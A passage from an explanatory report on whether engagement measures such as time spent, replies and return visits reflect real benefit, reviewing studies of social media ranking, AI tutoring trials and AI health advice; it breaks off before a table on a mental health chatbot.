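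The type of engagement seemed to matter. Each extra news feed bookmarked was associated with a rise in depressive language about 15 times as large as the rise for each extra comment. The two are hard to compare, because a comment is a single act and a bookmarked feed supplies headlines indefinitely. Bookmarking was also associated with fewer angry and negative words, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it made people feel worse. This is weak evidence that following the news lowers people's mood somewhat, though such an effect is plausible.

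### Political posts that people don't want

The political posts an algorithm shows people matter, as well as the amount of news they see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the effect of Twitter's algorithm beyond that of people's own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

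The algorithm mainly ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them. Compared with the most recent tweets, its selection differed as follows:

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
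| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for judging whether engagement is a valid proxy for user benefit. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform. People also slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall, so engagement was consistent with their preferences in general, but it was misleading for political tweets. A company that looked only at the average across all tweets would have missed this problem.

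The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet they were shown, whereas people normally scroll past many tweets. The views they held of the other side right after reading a tweet may not have lasted.

One remedy is to rank posts by stated preference, meaning what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted from the 20 or so they had rated. This feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other, which suggests that people dislike political abuse mainly when it targets their own side.

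Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race on Facebook, where people's stated preferences were less biased than the ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate than other kinds of in-group bias. If so, a feed could give people exactly what they want on reflection and still worsen how citizens regard each other. Better data about what users want would not resolve this conflict between two benefits.

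But this conflict may be fairly easy to reduce. Many tweets tied because users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without tilting towards the reader's own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool, which might contain more civil posts from the other side.

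People seem able to judge a feed by more than whether they like its posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished news that draws engagement from news an ideal feed should prioritise. They judged the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance.

### Likes, reposts and replies

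Part of the problem may be treating different kinds of engagement as equivalent. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They measured how closely the two matched with a correlation from −1 to 1.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote conflicted slightly with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was again clear only for Democrats.

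The researchers also checked how well people's own actions matched their values:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People usually like and repost posts they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

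Some invented numbers show what such a weight can do. Suppose a pleasant post has a 20% chance of getting a like from a user and a 0.1% chance of getting a reply. An infuriating post has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27, the scores are:

Pleasant post: 0.20 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.227

Infuriating post: 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29

The infuriating post ranks higher even though the user is ten times less likely to like it. Replying to it can lead the algorithm to show the user more posts of the same kind. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this loop explains the mismatch, and that it affects Democrats more because they see more posts on X that they want to argue with.

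They did not test this explanation with an experiment, and their table covers 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. But X seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait". Bier said that X had since given replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X greatly reduced the problem by changing how it weighted replies, while keeping engagement as an objective.

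### Poor sources get more likes

Likes and reposts may match people's values better than replies do, but they are not a good guide to accuracy. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed over 10 million posts with links to news sites, shared on seven platforms in January 2024. They rated the quality of 11,520 sites by combining the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

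The main comparison was between posts by the same person, so the results can't be explained by people who share poor sources having more followers. A user's posts got about 7% more likes and reposts when they linked to the lowest-quality sites than when they linked to the highest-quality ones. Posts linking to lower-quality sites did better on all seven platforms, whether the platform's users leaned left or right.

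High-quality news still got more engagement in total, because people shared much more of it. Someone who looked only at that total would conclude that good journalism does well on social media, and would miss that a given user's posts tended to get slightly more likes when they linked to lower-quality sites.

Ranking algorithms can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. People may react more to news that is novel, negative or moralising. The gap also seems to come more from low engagement with some well-known good sites, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, than from the success of poor ones, and paywalls did not explain it.

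A 7% gap isn't large. On X, the only platform with data on views, low quality was also only a fifth as strongly linked to views as to engagement. X's algorithm may have limited the spread of poor sources, although the shape of people's networks could also explain the weaker link. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so a careful article on a poor site counts as low quality. But the result is still a reason for concern about any system that treats likes as evidence of good information.

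### Do calmer feeds drive users away?

A company might still worry that a less divisive feed would lose users. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own ranking algorithms. According to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one showed the newest posts first. The third, the "diversified" feed, gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to constructive posts.

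Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it saw their network as more hostile to the other side and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Yet they did not post, like or share significantly more than people with the other feeds. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

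This looks more encouraging than the experiments in which researchers hid toxic posts, where engagement fell and, in one experiment, loneliness rose. One possible reason is that the diversified feed mainly reduced the influence of a few extreme strangers, while hiding every toxic post also hides some that friends wrote. But Bluesky's users lean left, and two months may be too short to show whether people would stay.

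Stray and colleagues' five new rankings together reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. The rankings also narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own political side and the other side by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States in recent decades, so the change would undo around two and a half years of growth.

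Polarisation fell on both platforms, but time spent rose on X and fell on Facebook. Judged by engagement alone, the change would have looked like an improvement on X and a setback on Facebook. The result for X also suggests that its existing algorithm was not maximising time spent, so a platform may not always have to choose between engagement and civic benefits such as lower polarisation.

Other experiments on X suggest that ranking can affect political attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), more than 1,200 volunteers used altered feeds for ten days before the election. Those who saw fewer polarising posts felt warmer towards the other side, Scientific American reports. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's algorithm or a chronological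 feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm raised engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Changing people's opinions isn't necessarily harmful, but it affects public life, and a company would never learn about that effect from engagement data.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes from switching to a chronological feed. All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If a whole platform changed its ranking, politicians and journalists might start writing different posts, and that could have a larger effect than anything the experiments measured.

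### Assistants as a source of news

People now also ask assistants about politics. A Pew survey cited in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that about 42% of those users search for information with them. An assistant doesn't have to rank angry strangers' posts, so it could avoid much of what goes wrong on feeds. But people often get a single answer from an assistant and have nothing to compare it with, which is less of a problem on feeds.

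Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Usage data would not reveal the factual errors. When Bing showed poor results, people noticed and searched again, but someone who asks for a registration deadline and gets a clear but wrong date has no reason to ask again, and may well return the next day with another question. Some people will discover the mistake when it's too late to register, but they are unlikely to report it to the chatbot, and elections are too infrequent for a fall in return visits to give early warning. A company would have to check the answers against official information, which it could do before any voter had relied on them.

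## Does time on a learning tool measure learning?

Learning algebra takes practice, and practice takes time, whereas an assistant can give someone a voter registration deadline in seconds. Minutes on a learning tool should therefore reflect benefit better than minutes spent looking something up. Time can still be a misleading measure, because pupils may spend it on exercises they already find easy, as in the invented arithmetic app, or let the tool solve the problems for them. Learners can also misjudge their own progress, and may prefer what feels most productive even when something else would teach them more.

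### Half an hour of maths a week

*Time in School* (Kraft and Novicoff, 2024) reviewed the causal research on extra school time and found that it raises achievement. The gains are usually small to medium and depend on how schools use the time. Makers of maths software often report larger gains. Khan Academy, an online practice site, studied 99 American school districts and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations among pupils who used the site for the recommended 30 minutes a week or more.

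But only 4.7% of pupils used it that much, as Laurence Holt points out in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). Those pupils may have been more motivated, or had teachers who were keener on the program. Holt suggests they might have done just as well with pencil and paper.

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026) deals with much of this problem. It uses three years of data on over 200,000 pupils to compare years in which the same teacher's classes, or the same school's, practised more or less on Khan Academy. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that the researchers measured each pupil's exposure by their classmates' average use, so a keen pupil's extra practice couldn't inflate the result. Changes in maths practice didn't predict reading scores, though they probably would have if teachers had simply been teaching better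 in the years with more practice.

Classes that practised for about 11 minutes a week gained 0.031 SD in maths over the year. Gains rose roughly in line with time, which implies a gain of about 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes, a third of the 0.26 SD in the earlier study. The two studies differ in other ways, but selection could easily account for most of the gap.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a similar figure from a randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial assigned some year groups to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in sessions for pupils who were behind in maths. These pupils practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week more than the control group, and their scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year.

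Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a third figure from the trial, 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he points out that about two in five pupils left the sessions during the study because they had improved, and that in 14 of the 18 schools the control group was using other maths software. Both are good reasons to think the lower figures understate the benefit of practice. But the lower figures come directly from the random assignment, and even 0.14 SD is well below 0.26.

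Extra minutes account for much less of the result in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026). All 83 Indian schools in this trial had Khan Academy, but a random group also got a staff member whose only job was to make sure pupils used it well. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. At the American rate, 40 extra minutes a week would raise scores by only about 0.11 standard deviations. The new staff supervised lessons, monitored progress and worked with teachers to choose the content, so pupils probably learned more per minute. Pupils may also gain more from software where ordinary teaching is weaker.

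Minutes therefore seem a reasonable measure of learning when a teacher sets the work and pupils can't easily pad the time. They seem a weaker measure when a company raises them by changing its product.

### More activity without more learning

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tried two design changes with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils and tested the pupils a week later. One change required pupils to show mastery of an exercise before moving on. More pupils then got three correct answers in a row, but the rule alone did not improve scores on the later test. A company that measured learning by runs of correct answers would have overestimated the rule's benefit.

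The other change was help from an AI tutor. Pupils who had it worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more of them correctly. After a mistake, they needed fewer attempts to get back to a correct answer. Judging the tutor by the number of questions attempted would therefore have made it look like a failure. There was some sign that pupils with both the AI and the mastery rule scored better a week later, mainly on material they had practised, but the effect was only marginally significant. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints" of a benefit over having no AI.

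Encouraging pupils to use a tool can also raise use without raising achievement. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study by Robinson and colleagues in which young children used a literacy program more when human tutors encouraged them, but didn't learn more. However, pupils still averaged only about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Robinson told Chalkbeat that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed" to find out whether the tutoring worked.

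Streaks and reminders in language apps raise the same issue. A learner who opens the app to save a 200-day streak might study new grammar for half an hour or repeat an easy exercise for one minute, and the streak grows by one day either way. Streaks and reminders are designed to keep people coming back, so higher retention wouldn't show that they help people learn. A company would also have to test learners' proficiency.

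Scoring rules can discourage learning. Holt describes a maths program that offered videos explaining difficult concepts. The program counted watching the videos as taking hints and deducted points for it, and few pupils watched them.

### When the tool does the work

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran the best-known experiment on AI help that replaces effort, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without help. For the practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had a guarded version of that chatbot. The guarded version had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the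 full answer.

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on the exam, where pupils solved similar problems alone. The guarded tutor avoided most of that harm. It raised practice scores by 127% but made no clear difference to exam scores.

Pupils seem more likely to have copied the open chatbot's answers without taking in the method, right or wrong, than to have been confused by its errors. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot was right only about half the time, but its errors in logic lowered practice scores without clearly lowering scores on the matching exam questions.

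Pupils spent 13% longer with the guarded tutor than with the open chatbot and sent it more messages, because they had to explain their attempts and ask for help. The guarded tutor was also the less harmful of the two, so the school would have made the better choice if it had chosen between them by engagement. But it could not have told from engagement whether either was better than having no AI.

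Time spent can be a poor measure of learning when people use the same tool in different ways, as a trial with programmers shows. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. But they averaged 50% on a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand.

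The researchers then watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the AI, which Anthropic describes in its summary of the trial:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average minutes on the tasks | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
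| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The fastest and the slowest groups both scored poorly. The 12 people in the three low-scoring groups took about 24 minutes on average, and the 12 in the high-scoring groups took about 23. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, better programmers may have asked better questions. But a company that saw only minutes and messages couldn't have told who was learning and who was stuck.

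### When an ordinary chatbot helps

Open access to a chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI. This group scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later the group was still 0.21 SD ahead, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

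Some of the first gain may come from cheating. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and the researchers estimate that this explains around a fifth of the difference. Nobody broke the rules during the second test.

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, so time spent would not have shown the gain. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked the AI to explain concepts, while the Turkish pupils mostly asked for answers, which may be why the two experiments had such different results.

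Students who had the AI do the work for them wrote essays that graders rated 1.50 SD above the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were rated 0.14 SD below the control group's. These students were only 9% of those who used AI, a handful of people, and they may already have been less interested in the topic. However, Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

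Their review also includes a study of Chinese secondary pupils that suggests a better use for time data. Pupils who used AI did worse in exams, but the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same. If that holds elsewhere, a sudden fall in homework time could be a useful warning that the AI is doing the work, although a long session doesn't prove learning.

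Making help easier to get can encourage this kind of delegation. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied how easy it was to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when it was easier. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated their ability. The researchers randomised how easy it was to ask but not the requests, so weaker solvers may have asked more. But people who put more effort into solving puzzles alone also improved more, which fits the finding that people acted less on goals an AI had written for them.

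### Learning more while feeling that you learn less

Asking learners how much they have learned, instead of counting their minutes, can give the wrong answer. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory college physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups had the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

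Some students told the researchers in interviews that the active classes felt "disjointed" and that they worried nobody would correct their mistakes, according to The Hechinger Report. A fluent lecture makes the material seem easier than it is, whereas students notice the difficulty when they struggle with a problem. In their account of the study, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that this struggle is a sign of deep learning.

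The AI trials found similar errors. The Turkish pupils with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. But in Contractor and Reyes's study, students scored higher after using AI without rating their own knowledge any higher. Learners can therefore overestimate or underestimate what they have learned, which makes their impressions hard to correct with a simple adjustment.

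This problem affects return visits as well as surveys. If learners could choose between a smooth explanation and an exercise that made them struggle, many would probably go back to the explanation. None of these trials tested that choice directly.

### More learning in less time

The strongest evidence against using time to measure learning comes from an effective AI tutor. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared the tutor with active classes in a Harvard physics course. Each student had one lesson in class and another with the tutor, in random order. Students learned significantly more with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. Oreopoulos and Low put the learning gain at roughly double that of the classes.

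The comparison is demanding because students already learn more in active classes than in lectures. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor had the same feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class, according to KQED, and he instructed it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The test came immediately after the lesson, so it's unclear how much of the advantage lasted.

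Later trials suggest that good AI tutoring isn't limited to one course. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, defined as a difference of less than 0.25 standard deviations either way, though a difference that small could still matter to a school. Oreopoulos and Low also review a trial of Google's LearnLM model in five British secondary schools. Pupils did at least as well with AI-drafted messages as with human tutors alone, but an expert checked each draft before sending it.

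*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that teachers had designed for their own courses. Among 7,200 students over three semesters, the tools improved scores on supervised, in-person exams, where it was hard for students to pass off the AI's work as their own. This is good evidence that AI can help in ordinary teaching.

### Practice scores and later scores

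Most of the AI trials tested learning within minutes or hours. The table separates results during practice from results without help:

| Trial and change | During practice | Same day, without help | A week or more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Scores +48% | Scores −17% | Not measured |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Scores +127% | No clear change | Not measured |
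| Shen and Tamkin, coding assistant | About 2 minutes faster, possibly chance | 50%, against 67% without AI | Not measured |
| Contractor and Reyes, any AI allowed | Essay quality +0.34 SD | Test +0.28 SD | Test +0.21 SD, not quite significant |
| Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, mastery rule alone | More runs of three correct answers | Not measured | No clear gain |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy with Khanmigo | About 30 more minutes a week | Not measured | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |

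Measures of success during practice, such as correct answers and finished essays, mostly rose whether or not people learned. Time spent was a somewhat better guide to learning, because it rose in the maths trial that improved achievement and was higher with the less harmful of the two Turkish tutors. But it did not reflect the American undergraduates' gain from AI, and it would have made the slower physics lesson look better.

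More usage data wouldn't necessarily solve this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) analysed the records of 10,419 people who practise on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The same pattern of activity can mean that one person is avoiding practice and another is getting more out of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the related argument that records of AI use mainly show people using skills they already have, and show much less about whether they are forming new ones.

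### Will learners choose the better tutor?

The Turkish pupils couldn't switch from the guarded tutor to the open chatbot, but people at home can. If they do, a company that optimises for return visits might drop the guarded version, even if users spend longer on each problem with it.

Khanmigo, which also withholds answers, gives some reason for concern. In the Tennessee trial, 96% of pupils tried it, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A press account summarised by EdWorkingPapers attributes this to the tutor's refusal to give answers. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test a version that gave answers. Use may also have been low because pupils had to open the tutor themselves for most of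 the trial, and because many people avoid asking for help even from a teacher.

Khan Academy set the tutor to open by default in January 2026, late in the trial, and has since redesigned its product so that Khanmigo takes part throughout practice. Pupils will almost certainly send more messages because the tutor now starts the conversation. That increase wouldn't show that they learn more, but the physics trial gives some reason to hope they will, since students there felt more engaged with a tutor that made them think first.

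## Does frequent use show that health advice is helping?

Someone who asks an assistant about a rash may never find out whether the answer was right, whereas a pupil can take a test to check what they have learned. By March 2026, about a third of American adults were using AI for health information or advice, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026). In a survey from early that year, 65% of adults who used AI this way said that getting information quickly was a major reason.

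Many of them have a single question. Others follow a course of treatment in an app for several weeks, and some keep asking for reassurance about the same fear. Extra use should mean something different in each case:

| Use | What the person needs | Longer sessions | More return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off question | The right decision, such as whether to see a doctor | Helpful if they bring out missing symptoms, otherwise a cost | Suggest trust, which may be misplaced |
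| Course of treatment | Lasting improvement | Depends on what happens in them | Helpful until the person has recovered |
| Repeated reassurance | Less need to ask | May prolong the worry | Often part of the problem |

### Accurate models and badly advised patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

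When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models named one in at most 34.5% of cases. They did no better than the control group at this or at deciding what to do.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this gap to people leaving out or misdescribing important information. If so, a longer conversation could help, and their experiment supports this. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five chatbots built on the same Google model. One let the user lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information, either by asking about things like when the symptoms began or by continuing for a minimum number of turns.

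The researchers judged accuracy using people who also reported a clinician's diagnosis, and counted a chatbot as right if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The four interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. A company that wanted to keep health conversations short would have chosen the least accurate of the five. But the experiment measured whether the chatbot could list the right diagnosis, which the model also did well in Bean and colleagues' study when it had all the facts. It didn't show whether users then made better decisions.

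Health advice sometimes doesn't improve the decisions of people who use it. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 600 German adults judged how urgently someone with certain symptoms needed care, before and after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, but ChatGPT's didn't raise it (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

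Most of the difference came from cases that people could safely treat at home. People recognised 36.9% of these cases with Ada, up from 13.1%, and 8.1% with ChatGPT, down from 16.3%. An unnecessary appointment is usually a much smaller mistake than a missed emergency, so ChatGPT's advice may have been less harmful than its score suggests. Participants read a fixed screen of advice instead of having a conversation, and newer models may do better.

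### Satisfied, confident and wrong

Usage data may not show when people get wrong medical answers. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and let them search the web. One group saw ordinary search results. Another also saw an AI-written summary at the top of the page, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer.

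Only 43.2% of the people who saw the summary answered correctly, compared with 65.9% of those who saw ordinary results. The two groups were almost equally confident (5.27 and 5.33 on a seven-point scale) and didn't differ significantly in how many searches they made or pages they opened. The experiment shows that people can be misled without becoming less confident. Because the summary was wrong by design, the experiment can't show how often real summaries mislead people.

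A third group had the same wrong summary and a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but wouldn't answer the question. Of the 92 people in this group, 89 used the chatbot, for about three minutes on average. But only 42.4% of the group opened any search results, compared with 85.2% of those who had ordinary results. Talking about checking sources seems to have replaced some of the checking. The group got 52.2% of answers right, which was not clearly different from the result with ordinary search.

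Readers also struggle to tell good medical answers from bad ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked people to rate answers without telling them who had written each one. Answers from GPT-3 that physicians had judged to be of low accuracy scored 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness, while doctors' answers scored 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but its answers matter here only as a test of readers' judgment.

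People are slow to learn from these mistakes, because most minor illnesses get better anyway. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people with a sore throat recover within a week whatever they do. If an assistant gives all of them useless advice, 90 will have some reason to think it worked, and the other ten may blame the illness. Most of the 100 could be satisfied and come back with their next question, and a company that looked at satisfaction and retention would think the product was successful.

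In a trial by Google researchers, 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*). Clinicians later rated a sample of the conversations for qualities such as safety and completeness. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with patients' satisfaction or their desire to use the chatbot again.

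The researchers tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so they could have missed a weaker one. Clinicians also rated over 90% of the conversations as safe, which left little variation in safety for patients to notice.

In the trial, engagement was a better guide to quality when comparing designs than when comparing individual conversations. Some patients used a plain chatbot, and others used one that led them through steps such as gathering their history and drawing up questions for the doctor. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as complete, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones. More patients with the structured version said they would probably use it again (76.6% against 65.8%). Asking patients about reuse would have led Google to the better design, even though it couldn't identify the better conversations. This is only one comparison, and patients who say they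 would use a chatbot again may not do so. Too few people answered the follow-up survey to show whether their appointments went better.

### Following advice without feeling better

A company might look for stronger evidence than return visits, such as whether people act on the advice. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

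Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and 62% said so even when the problem was very severe. But the wellbeing of those who had discussed a problem was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. It had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant.

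People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the control group, where 59.5% followed a suggestion about their hobbies. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both take advice and feel better later. The number of messages, questions and objections people sent did not predict whether they followed the advice, so a livelier conversation wasn't a sign that the advice had more influence.

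This is good evidence against using conversation length or compliance to measure wellbeing, but weaker evidence that the advice was useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one. Someone whose knee hurts less after doing the recommended exercises might also score the same on a general wellbeing survey. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, and each person had only one conversation.

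People's reports of what they did may be unreliable too. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when the researchers attached incentives to that behaviour.

### Enough use to achieve the aim

Treatment, unlike advice, usually takes repeated effort. Someone learning to manage panic attacks or change their diet will need to use an app more than once. Yardley and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Promoting Effective Engagement with Digital Behavior Change Interventions*, suggest aiming for "effective engagement", which means enough use to achieve the intended outcome, beyond which more use has no value in itself.

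How much use is enough depends on the treatment and the person. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change* points out that one intensive session may be enough to teach someone a skill, while another person may need brief, well-timed prompts for a long time. A smoker who quits smoking in the sixth week and deletes the app would count as a failure in retention data, while one who opens it every day for a year and still smokes would count as a success.

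Too little use is a more common problem than too much. *Predicting Disengagement to Better Support Outcomes in a Web-Based Weight Loss Program* notes that most people who start a digital health programme stop using it within weeks. An app can't help people who quit before learning anything from it, which is a reason to track engagement.

People who use digital mental health tools more also tend to do better, Gan and colleagues (2021) found in their meta-analysis of trials, *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes*. But the link between use and changes in health behaviour is often not strong. *Using an Analysis of Behavior Change to Inform Effective Digital Intervention Design* notes that a large number of log-ins could mean either that someone is committed or that the site is hard to use.

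Regular use of a health app can predict recovery without causing it. The Coronary Drug Project, which tested a cholesterol drug on men who had had a heart attack, found a similar pattern with a placebo. In 1980 its researchers reported that about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the men who took them regularly must have differed in other ways, such as being healthier to begin with or taking better care of themselves. People who use an app regularly may differ from other users in the same ways.

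### Regular visits to Ash

This problem affects the most detailed recent study of how people use a mental health chatbot. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Two of the four researchers work for the company, and the other two have received money from it.

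After four weeks, users reported better sleep, more satisfaction with their lives and relationships, and slightly more days out of the house. The improvements ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers then asked which engagement measures predicted how people were doing at the end, after allowing for how they were doing at the start:

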